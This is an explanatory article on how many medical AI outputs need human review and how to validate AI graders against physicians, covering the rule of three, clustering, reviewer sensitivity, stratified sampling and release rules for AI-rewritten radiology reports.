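Some disagreement is error. A reviewer may skip a line, misread a dose or judge the same answer differently later in the day, and recording these mistakes as clinical opinion helps nobody. Clear criteria can help even in a difficult field. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and human raters then reached substantial agreement. However, the raters were not specialists and may have agreed partly because they had no strong views that conflicted with the criteria.

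Jafari and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between their three psychiatrists was principled. In interviews, one said they looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and the third about whether it would suit people from different cultures. They disagreed more on replies about suicide than on replies about ADHD, so averaging would hide the most disagreement where the stakes are highest. The researchers are also sceptical of adjudication because it would force an expert to give up a defensible position when, as one psychiatrist pointed out, there is no objective test for a good response.

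This is a strong argument against treating an average as the truth, but it doesn't show that the disagreement can't be resolved. The psychiatrist who gave a 2 to 92% of replies wanted each one to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. All three reviewers could probably agree on whether a given reply meets each of these standards. They disagree about whether the statement should be compulsory, which is for the people responsible for the tool to decide. Once they have decided, reviewers can score replies on two yes/no criteria instead of one contested scale.

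Other disagreements point to a question the tool should have included. In one AcuityBench case, a person had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. The outside physician chose the emergency department, while GPT-5.4, used to settle the panel's disagreement, chose monitoring at home. Both noted that it was unclear whether the pupils had always been unequal. Asking the person this before giving advice would remove much of the reason for the disagreement, but a majority vote on the original answer would not have revealed the need to ask.

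Some disagreement will remain because physicians with the same facts tolerate different amounts of risk. Jafari and colleagues recommend that when disagreement is high, the system should act more cautiously or a person should review the case. In triage, though, sending every ambiguous AcuityBench patient to the emergency department would mean sending 217 of the 667 that physicians rated, including many whom most of the panel would have treated elsewhere.

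## How many outputs must be reviewed?

Reviewers' time is limited, so a team has to choose how many outputs to review and how many people will read each one. Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that there is no widely adopted method for calculating how many outputs need human review. The number depends mostly on what the team wants to find out.

| Question | Example | Outputs needed |
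|---|---|---|
| How good are the answers on average? | Mean score to within 0.2 points, if the standard deviation is 1 | 97 |
| How common is a known fault? | A rate of about 2%, to within 1 percentage point | 753 |
| Is one tool safer than another? | 6.6% unsafe against 14.8%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | about 220 from each |
| Do two reviewers agree? | A kappa of 0.90 to within 0.1, if they flag half the outputs | 73 |
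| Can a rare dangerous failure be ruled out? | A rate of 0.1% or more, if no failures turn up | 2,995 |

These figures assume 95% confidence and independent outputs. Estimating an average score takes few outputs because every score adds information about it. The margin of error for n scores is 1.96 × standard deviation / √n, so 97 scores with a standard deviation of 1 give a margin of 0.2. Detecting a rare failure takes far more outputs, because nearly every output will look fine whether the tool fails once in 1,000 cases or never.

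Published comparisons often review too few answers to detect differences in safety. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, reviewers judged five chatbots' answers to 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis. They rated 6.6% of ChatGPT's answers and 14.8% of Doubao's as unsafe or potentially unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that this is "not evidence of equivalent safety". If those were the true rates, reviewers would need about 220 answers from each chatbot to have a good chance of detecting the difference, though fewer may be enough if both chatbots answer the same questions.

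### The rule of three

If a tool gives dangerous advice at a rate p and its outputs are independent, the chance that n outputs contain no dangerous advice is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 outputs contain none, so finding none in 100 is weak evidence against a 1% rate.

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

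n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples above 30 and advise surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero. The exact limits are:

| Outputs, none of them a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
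|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 201 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Two of these sizes come from a chatbot test with 27 scenarios and a review of 201 AI-drafted replies to patients. The limits show what a clean result would mean at those sizes, not what the studies found. Even after 2,995 clean outputs, a tool could give dangerous advice to 1,000 of every million patients.

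If one output in the sample fails, a team needs to review 473 outputs instead of 299 to rule out a 1% failure rate. A tool also needs a true failure rate well below 1% to have a good chance of producing a sample with no failures. At a true rate of 0.5%, it would produce 299 outputs without a failure only 22% of the time, and at 0.1%, 74% of the time.

Published limits are often a little higher than 3/n. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a study of answers for parents of children with low platelet counts, gives an upper limit of 8.8% for a chatbot with no unsafe answers out of 40, while the rule of three gives 7.5%. The limits differ because most software calculates a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the error can only be at the upper end, so the "95%" interval really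 gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also arrives at 299 outputs for a 1% rate, and calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. After 520 clean outputs, the odds that a tool fails 1% of the time rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it fails 0.1% of the time rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. A few hundred outputs can therefore resolve a disagreement about common failures but do little to resolve one about rare failures.

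### When 320 outputs count as 32

The rule of three counts independent outputs, but test sets often contain many versions of the same case. If a tool misjudges the asthma attack when the patient is a man, it will probably misjudge it when the patient is a woman. The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results for versions of the same scenario. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses this formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

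Suppose a team writes 20 scenarios in 16 versions each, for 320 outputs. If the correlation between versions of a scenario (ρ) is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.6 = 10, so the 320 outputs give only as much information as 32 independent ones. If none of the 320 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 9%, compared with 0.9% if all the outputs were independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale from versions that always succeed or fail together, where each scenario counts once, to unrelated versions, where every output counts.

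Failures do cluster this way. In *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling*, five chatbots each answered 42 questions, and all 11 unsafe answers came from three of the questions. All five chatbots failed the one about getting in and out of bed soon after surgery. A rough calculation from these counts gives a ρ of about 0.7, which means the 210 answers provide as much information as about 54 independent ones. The 64 emergency answers in the ChatGPT Health test all came from two illnesses, so they also provide much less information than 64 independent answers would.

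Repeating a prompt word for word adds even less variety. Eroğlu and Eroğlu (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, ran 60 invented cervical screening scenarios three times each. When the prompt named the relevant guideline, GPT-5.3 made no unsafe major errors in 180 answers. After adjusting for the repeats, the researchers put the lower limit on its error-free rate at 94%, so the error rate could be as high as 6%. Sixty error-free outputs would give the same limit, while 180 independent ones would have lowered it to 2%.

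A team can't estimate ρ from a sample with no failures, because it can't see whether failures cluster within scenarios. It has to estimate ρ from earlier failures or, to be cautious, count each scenario once, however many times it was run. Repeated runs still help to find intermittent failures. If a tool gets a scenario wrong in a fifth of its attempts, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while 16 runs will almost certainly reveal it.

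Some teams allow for clustering when they plan the sample. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed a tool already advising clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. They wanted to estimate the rate of faults as rare as 2% to within one percentage point, which takes 753 independent cases. They doubled that to about 1,500 to allow for clustering (a design effect of 2). After exclusions they had 1,469 cases, and physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%).

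### 600 outputs read once, or 200 read three times

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If a reviewer catches only a share s of them, n outputs read once are worth n × s outputs read perfectly, and a clean sample limits the failure rate to about:

3 / (n × s)

Suppose a team can collect 600 ratings. It can have one person review each of 600 outputs, or three people review each of 200. If one reviewer catches a share s of the failures, and one objection is enough to flag an output, three independent reviewers catch a share of 1 − (1 − s)³. They catch more of the failures in the outputs they read, but they read a third as many outputs.

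| Share of failures one reviewer catches | Limit from 600 outputs read once | Limit from 200 outputs read three times |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.63% | 1.51% |
| 50% | 1.00% | 1.71% |
| 20% | 2.50% | 3.07% |

In every row, having reviewers read different outputs gives a tighter limit than having them read the same ones. Three reviewers who read the same output may all catch the same failure, but if each read a different output, they could find three. The advantage is smaller when each reviewer catches few failures, because they then rarely catch the same ones. It is larger when reviewers tend to miss the same failures.

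If every output is read only once, the team can't learn s, the share of errors its reviewers catch. A team that assumes its reviewers catch every error will report a limit of 0.5%, but if they catch only half, the limit should be 1%.

Overlapping reviews provide one way to estimate s. If a second reviewer finds ten real failures and the first reviewer caught eight of them, the first catches about 80% of failures. This estimate is too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same failures, because a failure they both miss isn't counted. The cases read twice must also contain enough failures. Agweyu and colleagues had a random 10% of their cases, about 150, read twice. Physicians found major safety concerns in 2.5% of all cases, so those 150 would include only about four such cases.

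For rare failures, it is better to plant outputs with known dangers among the real ones. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the estimate of s is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. A cautious team would use 67%, and the limit for 600 outputs would then be 0.75%. The planted outputs must look like the tool's own, because obvious mistakes would inflate the estimate of s, and reviewers must not know which outputs are planted.

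In experiments outside medicine, too, spreading reviews over more items has mostly worked better than reviewing fewer items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating documents once each gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels across more items did better than concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, though the researchers don't present this as a universal rule.

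Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, came to a different conclusion. They simulated comparisons of two AI models on subjective ratings, such as how toxic a comment is, and found that up to 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than more items with fewer ratings. But they treated the whole range of opinion about an item as the right answer, and measuring that range takes many people. Their approach may suit ratings of empathy, but it is much less suited to checking for dangerous doses, since one reviewer who spots a dangerous dose is enough to prompt a second look.

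Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset and the measure. They also showed that ratings by the same person are not independent. In a dataset where people rated comments in batches of 20, accounting for this dependence raised the number of ratings needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A team that has each of 600 outputs read once should therefore divide them at random among several reviewers. In the Kenyan study, one physician accounted for 10 of the 37 major safety concerns.

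### How many outputs a kappa needs

The number of double-read outputs needed to estimate kappa depends on how often reviewers flag an output. In the earlier example, two reviewers agreed on 95 of 100 outputs, with a kappa of 0.26. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.71, so the reviewers could be doing no better than chance or agreeing substantially. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 2,000 outputs. If the same reviewers flagged about half the outputs and still agreed on 95%, 73 outputs would be enough for the same precision.

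A team can balance flagged and unflagged outputs by adding suspect ones to the sample, but the resulting kappa won't apply to the tool's ordinary outputs, where flags are rare. The enriched sample is more useful for estimating the share of dangerous outputs each reviewer catches and the share of safe ones each wrongly flags. Those rates carry over to ordinary outputs better than kappa does, provided the added outputs are about as hard to judge.

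### Sampling by urgency and patient group

A random sample can be large and still contain few of the cases that matter. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a post-release audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. Ash had given crisis resources in all six, so the researchers report an upper limit of 0.50% (3/600) on missed cases.

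That limit is a share of all conversations, including the 594 with no crisis to miss. Only six conversations involved a person at risk. The crisis was caught in all six, but with so few cases, the miss rate for people at risk could still be as high as 39%. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly sampled conversations to find 299 that involved a person at risk.

The same audit also used a language model to screen 20,000 conversations for risk. Clinicians read about 340 that the model had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had not. They confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in 80, and in three of those the chatbot had offered no crisis resources. Clinicians found no such failures in the 600 random conversations they read.

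A triage team can oversample emergencies in a similar way and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 2% of a tool's users need the emergency department, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 12 of them. The team instead divides users into urgency levels, called strata, and draws a set number from each:

| Care needed | Share of users | Outputs reviewed | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
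| Emergency department now | 2% | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Doctor in 24 to 48 hours | 18% | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Later appointment or staying at home | 80% | 150 | 3 | 2% |

The raw failure rate is 24 out of 600, or 4%, but this overstates how often ordinary users get bad advice. Weighting each rate by its share of users gives:

0.02 × 5% + 0.18 × 4% + 0.80 × 2% = 2.4%

Kim describes the general method, which weights each reviewed output by the inverse of its chance of selection. Oversampling makes the overall rate less precise, but the team learns much more about emergencies. The margin of error here is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a random sample of 600. The team should report the 5% separately, since it barely shows in the weighted average.

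A team can reweight results only if it knows how common each kind of case is. Eroğlu and Eroğlu deliberately included many complex scenarios, and error rates rose from 3.1% in simple ones to 29% in complex ones. Their overall error rates therefore depend heavily on the mix they chose, and don't show how often a model would make errors in a real clinic.

Each patient group also needs a large enough sample. Agweyu and colleagues sampled age groups in proportion to their numbers, which left only 14 patients aged 60 or over. None received harmful advice, and the published table gives the interval for that rate as 0% to 0%. An exact two-sided interval would run up to 23%. Anglin warns that the textbook formula for a confidence interval becomes unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval. Ruling out a 1% failure rate separately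 in five age groups would take 299 outputs without a failure in each group, or 1,495 in total, about as many as the whole Kenyan sample.

A larger sample doesn't make up for leaving out a group of patients. Brodeur and colleagues had no safety stops in 100 patients' conversations with AMIE, which would put the upper limit on the rate of such stops at about 3%. But they had screened out pregnant patients, people whose main complaint was mental health and anyone needing emergency care, so the limit doesn't apply to those groups.

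### 201 replies chosen for variety

A team that doesn't yet know how its tool fails may learn more from purposive sampling, which means picking cases by hand for variety. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages at a US medical centre. Analysts took the 400 most recent messages to six primary care clinicians and selected 200 that differed in content, language and complexity. The drafting tool, from the records company Epic, ran on GPT-3.5, which is now outdated.

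The team revised the tool's instructions over several rounds, and the clinicians read between 30 and 200 drafts in each. Two physicians then reviewed 201 replies from the last rounds. They read the first half together, listing strengths and faults until they found nothing new to add. They coded the rest separately and settled their differences by discussion. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.55 for 69 replies to general messages and 0.59 for 30 replies to clerical ones.

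Seventy-three percent of the replies had at least one fault. Faults outnumbered strengths in how the replies gave information, asked questions and responded to emotion. One patient asked about donating a kidney and got information about donating blood. Of the 56 general replies with faulty information, 34 didn't address what the patient needed to know and 11 were wrong.

These categories could go straight into a rubric. A random sample of the same size might have contained many near-identical refill requests and fewer kinds of fault. But the 73% is not an estimate for the clinicians' whole inbox, because the analysts chose the messages for variety. It can't be reweighted either, since nobody recorded each message's chance of selection. The replies are also clustered, because all the messages came from six clinicians' patients and some were used more than once. Even if all 201 replies had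 been faultless, the 1.5% limit would not have applied, because it assumes a random sample of independent outputs.

### When the tool changes

If reviewers find no errors in a sample, that is evidence only about the version of the tool that produced it. A new underlying model or revised instructions can change any answer, so reviewers need a new sample after either change. They probably don't need one for a new appointment-booking page, if the advice stays the same. If the tool is extended to a new language or patient group, they need a sample in that language or from that group, even if the software is unchanged.

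A check of 30 outputs, as in the smallest of Lee and colleagues' rounds, has a 79% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of outputs, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects 1%. Checks of this size suit the early rounds, when faults are common, but can't replace a full sample before release.

Rerunning the old cases on the new version shows what has improved or got worse, but it is a poor way to rule out failures because the developers may have adjusted the tool until it passed those cases. If a team finds three failures in 299 outputs, fixes them and reruns the same cases without a failure, it can't claim an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. To claim that, it needs to test 299 new cases that the developers haven't seen and find no failures.

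Results from an earlier version can count toward the number required. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that when a sample contains no events, analysts should combine it with what they already know. They also warn that cautious upper limits can mislead when people use them as best estimates in later calculations. If the old version had 600 clean outputs and the team judged each to be worth a third of a new one, they would count as 200, and the team would need 99 clean outputs from the new version to reach 299. The fraction is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, so the team should choose it before seeing the new results. If the underlying model has changed, the team may have little reason to set the fraction above zero.

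## Can an AI grader take over part of the review?

Each new version of a tool needs a new sample, and clinicians can't reread hundreds of outputs every time a developer edits an instruction. Many developers therefore use an AI grader, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human reviewer. In the study of rubrics for 823 clinical cases, Shah and colleagues used an AI grader to score seven versions of a note-writing tool. It produced more than 216,000 scores, which would have taken a clinician 3,600 hours at one score a minute. The median score rose from about 83% to 95% with the version that switched to newer underlying models.

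AI graders are also cheap. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of 35 tests of medical AI, used a panel of three AI graders to score free-text answers. The panel cost at most $960 per model tested.

### Comparing a grader with physicians

To validate a grader, researchers have physicians and the grader apply the same rubric to the same outputs. They then compare how well the grader agrees with the physicians with how well the physicians agree with each other. They need the second figure because no grader can match two physicians who contradict each other.

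One way to measure this agreement is macro-F1, which OpenAI chose for HealthBench. For one label, such as "unsafe", F1 is:

F1 = 2 × outputs that both gave the label / (outputs the first gave it + outputs the second gave it)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, two reviewers both said "safe" 94 times and both said "unsafe" once. F1 is 188 / 193 = 0.97 for "safe" and 2 / 7 = 0.29 for "unsafe". Macro-F1 is therefore 0.63, even though the reviewers agreed on 95% of outputs. If the second reviewer had said "safe" every time, macro-F1 would be 0.49. Unlike kappa, macro-F1 does not correct for chance, so a worthless grader can score about 0.5.

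The largest comparison is in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases from Alibaba, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups of physicians judged the same answers from 11 AI models to 250 of the cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly still in specialist training, and the second had 45, mostly senior. The average macro-F1 between the two groups was 0.772. Because "yes" and "no" were about equally common, this corresponds to roughly 77% agreement and a kappa of about 0.54.

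| Grader | Macro-F1 with first group | Macro-F1 with second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

GPT-5.1 came close to the physicians' level but was stricter. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. By a rough calculation, in four out of five of its disagreements with the first group, the physicians marked the criterion as met and GPT-5.1 did not.

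The trained grader agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other. This is possible because a model trained on many physicians' decisions can learn what those decisions have in common without copying each physician's quirks. The grader's training did not include these 11 models' answers, but it probably included the same 250 cases and their criteria, so the grader might do less well on new cases.

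*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest raw agreement. Its benchmark, PhysAssistBench, tests assistants that help physicians search records and question patients. GPT-5.4-mini and human annotators agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. If both passed about 70% of items, as the grader did across the whole benchmark, kappa would be about 0.89. But the annotators were AI researchers, not physicians, and all the answers came from one model, GLM-5. Nearly half the items concerned facts that anyone could check against the record. The study doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether the grader agreed with them as often as a second person would.

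Real patients' messages and photographs are harder to judge. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, took cases from a Chinese online hospital and had three AI graders and a panel of physicians score Claude Opus 4.7's replies in 200 of them against 1,797 criteria. The AI graders agreed more with each other (AC1 of 0.87 to 0.89) than with the panel (0.81 to 0.83). They also scored the replies lower, at 49% to 53% on average, compared with the physicians' 59%. A pass mark chosen for one kind of reviewer therefore can't simply be used for the other.

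Most of that gap came from criteria for good behaviour, where GPT-5's AC1 with the panel was 0.77, compared with 0.92 on criteria for harmful or unsupported statements. But AC1 can be high even when graders disagree about rare faults.

Shah and colleagues asked whether an AI model could also write the rubric. An AI grader scored the notes in every case, so their results compare AI-written rubrics with clinicians' rubrics, not AI scoring with human scoring. For the first four versions of the tool, note rankings agreed more closely between two clinicians' rubrics (median tau 0.47 to 0.57) than between a clinician's rubric and the AI model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, agreement between a clinician's rubric and the AI model's was as high or higher (0.42 to 0.46, against 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics).

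This reversal happened partly because clinicians agreed with each other less on the later, mostly good notes. Agreement with the AI-written rubrics rose only slightly. An AI-written rubric cost $0.02 and a clinician's $29.50, but only the clinicians' rubrics had to pass the validity check. The notes were also clinical documentation, which is judged mainly on whether it matches the visit, whereas a triage message can match everything the patient said and still give dangerous advice.

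### Graders that contradict each other

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, found much worse agreement. They generated mental health questions from invented patients, collected about 29,000 answers from three models, and had three models grade them, including one that had also written some of the answers. The graders marked whether each answer suggested managing symptoms at home, seeking medical care, or getting tests or seeing a specialist. The average kappa between graders was 0.118. On the question about tests and specialists, two of them agreed 97.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.000, because both almost always answered no.

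The choice of grader could reverse a finding. The researchers compared answers to detailed messages with answers to vague ones. According to one grader, the answers to vague messages recommended medical care more often, but according to another, the same answers recommended it less often. Both differences were statistically significant, because a large sample reduces random noise but doesn't correct a grader's bias.

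The graders were small open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, far weaker than the ones Zhou and colleagues used, and one of them marked nearly every answer as recommending both home management and medical care. No human graded the answers, so we don't know which grader was most accurate. The study is good evidence against using an unvalidated grader, but it doesn't show that strong graders fail the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend using several graders and publishing how often they agree. That would have exposed the problem here, though graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

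### Is agreeing as well as physicians do enough?

Developers often argue that a grader is good enough once it agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other. This argument has some merit, since it seems arbitrary to accept any qualified physician as a reviewer but reject a grader whose ratings look just like a physician's. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* makes a stronger case by using the majority vote of seven physicians as the reference. The MedFactEval panel of ten AI graders reached a kappa of 0.81 with that vote on whether key facts appeared in clinical summaries, compared with 0.67 for a single physician.

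But the test is easy to pass when physicians often disagree with each other. Bedi and colleagues had 20 clinicians rate 56 outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Their panel of AI graders had an ICC of 0.47 with the clinicians, who averaged 0.43 with each other. In the journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that 0.47 may look modest but point out that it matches the agreement between human evaluators.

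The confidence interval for the 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which is too wide to establish that the panel did better than the clinicians. It did worse than they did on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46) and better on patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52). BERTScore, a program that measures how similar a text is to a reference answer and makes no medical judgement, would also have passed the test, with 0.44 overall.

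The comparison also favoured the AI panel. Bedi and colleagues compared the panel with the average of the clinicians' ratings, which is steadier than one clinician's ratings, but they compared the clinicians with each other in pairs. By a rough calculation from the clinicians' 0.43, a typical clinician would have an ICC of about 0.50 with the average of two colleagues, slightly above the panel's.

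Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a grader catches rare dangers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are dangerous, and two physicians each catch 80% of them and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other on about 90% of outputs. A grader that never flags anything agrees with each of them on 93.5%. Kappa and macro-F1 would reveal this problem, but they might not reveal a grader's failure on a single important criterion. Suppose each answer is graded on 30 criteria and physicians agree with each other on 77% of decisions. A grader that agreed with physicians at that same rate on 29 criteria, but decided "sends the patient to the emergency department" by coin toss, would lose only about one percentage point of overall agreement.

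*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as graders of German hospital texts, including letters to cancer patients in which the graders had to find clinical errors. The graders caught between 13% and 90% of the errors, depending on the model and its instructions. Their median agreement with the experts, measured by AC1, was about 0.84, but the grader that caught 90% had the lowest agreement, at 0.52. A team choosing its grader by agreement would therefore have rejected the one that caught the most errors.

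A grader may also make the same mistakes as the tool it grades. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health treated the man's ability to speak in full sentences as more reassuring than it was, and a grader built on the same or a similar model might mark that reasoning as correct. All three of MedHELM's graders were also among the nine models being graded. The MedRealMM graders agreed more closely with each other than with physicians, which is consistent with shared mistakes but could also mean that the graders were similarly strict for reasons unrelated to medical error.

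Graders may also prefer machine-written text. Pakull and colleagues showed their graders pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, and then swapped the order. All the graders changed their votes towards the model's summary more often than towards the person's. Physician-written criteria give some protection, but only against faults that the criteria list. For example, a grader that only has to find the words "go to the emergency department now" doesn't need to judge the asthma attack itself.

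Physicians also make mistakes, but different panel members make different ones, while a single AI grader repeats the same mistake across all the outputs it reads. A better validation would therefore report, for each must-pass criterion, how many known dangerous outputs the grader catches, including some from the tool it will grade.

### Ways to divide the work

Clinicians can decide what counts as a good answer and leave the repetitive scoring to an AI grader. Shah and colleagues recommend this, along with adding AI-written rubrics for wider coverage and keeping clinicians' rubrics as a check on them. This division of work suits comparisons between two versions, because a grader that is equally strict with both barely distorts the result. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 and the trained grader gave quite different scores but agreed on four of the top five models.

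Clinicians and an AI grader can also split the work by criterion. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares them on 640 ratings of answers to patients' eye questions. The grader agreed with a senior ophthalmologist on accuracy more closely than a junior colleague did (kappa 0.79 against 0.66), but less closely on completeness (0.44 against 0.57). A team with results like these could give the grader more of the accuracy checks and have clinicians check for omissions. For questions about surgery, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a kappa of 0.85 between the grader and physicians on a fixed set of four categories, so a tightly defined task probably helps.

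The grader can screen every output for danger while clinicians read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The table compares a grader that catches 80% of the dangerous outputs with one that catches 13%, the lowest rate Pakull and colleagues found.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 13% |
|---|---|---|
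| Outputs flagged | 575 | 508 |
| Dangerous outputs among them | 80 | 13 |
| Dangerous outputs left unflagged | 20 | 87 |
| Dangerous outputs expected in 600 random unflagged ones | 1.3 | 5.5 |

With the better grader, clinicians read 1,175 outputs and find about 81 dangerous ones, assuming they recognise each one they read. They would find about 12 if they picked the same number at random. A team needs the random sample to detect a poor grader. Without it, the team using the second grader would see 13 dangerous outputs in 10,000 and conclude that its tool was very safe.

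The sample gives only a rough estimate of how many dangerous outputs the grader missed. If clinicians find one in the 600, the best estimate is about 16 among all the unflagged outputs, but the 95% interval reaches nearly 90. A team that needs a tighter limit has to read more of the unflagged outputs, however well the grader did in validation.

A grader can also serve as a second reader. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI graders in healthcare, describes one that flagged drugs wrongly included in answers about asthma after human reviewers had missed them. The clinician should score the output before seeing the grader's score, since automation bias could otherwise lead the clinician to defer to it. A team also needs to keep the grader fixed while comparing versions of its tool. If the company behind the grader updates the model, the team needs to repeat the validation and rescore the old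 outputs, or it won't know whether a change in scores came from the tool or the grader.

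## How do review results decide whether a tool is released?

Before the ratings come in, the team sets a release rule that defines which ratings are good enough. For example, the team decides in advance whether to release a tool if reviewers rate 94% of its answers as safe. A rule can be used to release or withhold a single output, such as one patient's scan report, or a whole tool that reviewers have judged on a sample.

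### A rule for a single scan report

Patients in the US can often read their radiology reports online before a clinician has spoken to them, and some practices now use language models to rewrite the reports in plain language. Bonnie Armstrong and colleagues at Stanford published a rubric for checking these rewritten reports in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2026. AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes how the rubric works.

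Reviewers grade each report's clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity from 1 to 3, where 1 means unsafe or unacceptable. A 1 for anything except verbosity blocks the report, whatever its other grades, because the grades are never averaged. For example, a report with four 3s and a 1 for certainty is not sent, even though its average would be 2.6.

Nineteen people, including lay participants and specialists from several fields, developed the rubric through rounds of surveys and workshops. To test it, the team had ChatGPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 write reports of varying quality so that reviewers would have enough bad ones to grade.

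| Who graded | Agreement on grades | Matching release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 lay readers, six pairs of reports | alpha 0.51 with each other | 91.2% |
| 12 radiologists, the same six pairs | alpha 0.65 with each other | 95.8% |
| 80 lay readers, 480 reports | kappa 0.43 with reference grades | 73.5% |
| ChatGPT-5, 480 reports | kappa 0.44 with reference grades | 88.1% |

The 88.1% doesn't show that ChatGPT-5 makes better release decisions than the 80 lay readers, because the last column measures something different for each. The readers said whether they thought each report should go to the patient, and the researchers compared that opinion with the rule's result. ChatGPT-5 gave only grades, so the researchers applied the rule to its grades and to the reference grades and compared the results.

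In the first two groups, readers who had just graded a report usually agreed with the rule's result. In the wider field test, about a quarter of readers' decisions differed from the rule's result. Some readers may have wanted to send a report that the rule blocked, perhaps because they didn't mind its tone. Others may have wanted to hold back a report that the rule allowed, which would be more worrying because the rubric might be missing something. A team revising the rule needs to count these two kinds of mismatch separately.

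ChatGPT-5's release decisions matched well despite its moderate kappa, partly because the release rule treats a 2 and a 3 the same. If one grader gives a report all 2s and another gives it all 3s, they disagree on every quality but both release it. The 88.1% match rate, unlike kappa, also isn't corrected for agreement by chance.

For patients, the important errors are the unsafe reports that are released. ChatGPT-5's decisions differed from the reference on about 57 of the 480 reports. If it were wrong equally often about safe and unsafe reports, and 100 of every 1,000 reports were unsafe, it would release about 12 unsafe reports and block about 107 safe ones. Unsafe reports would fall from 10% to 1.5% of those reaching patients, but someone would have to reread about 195 blocked reports, more than half of them safe.

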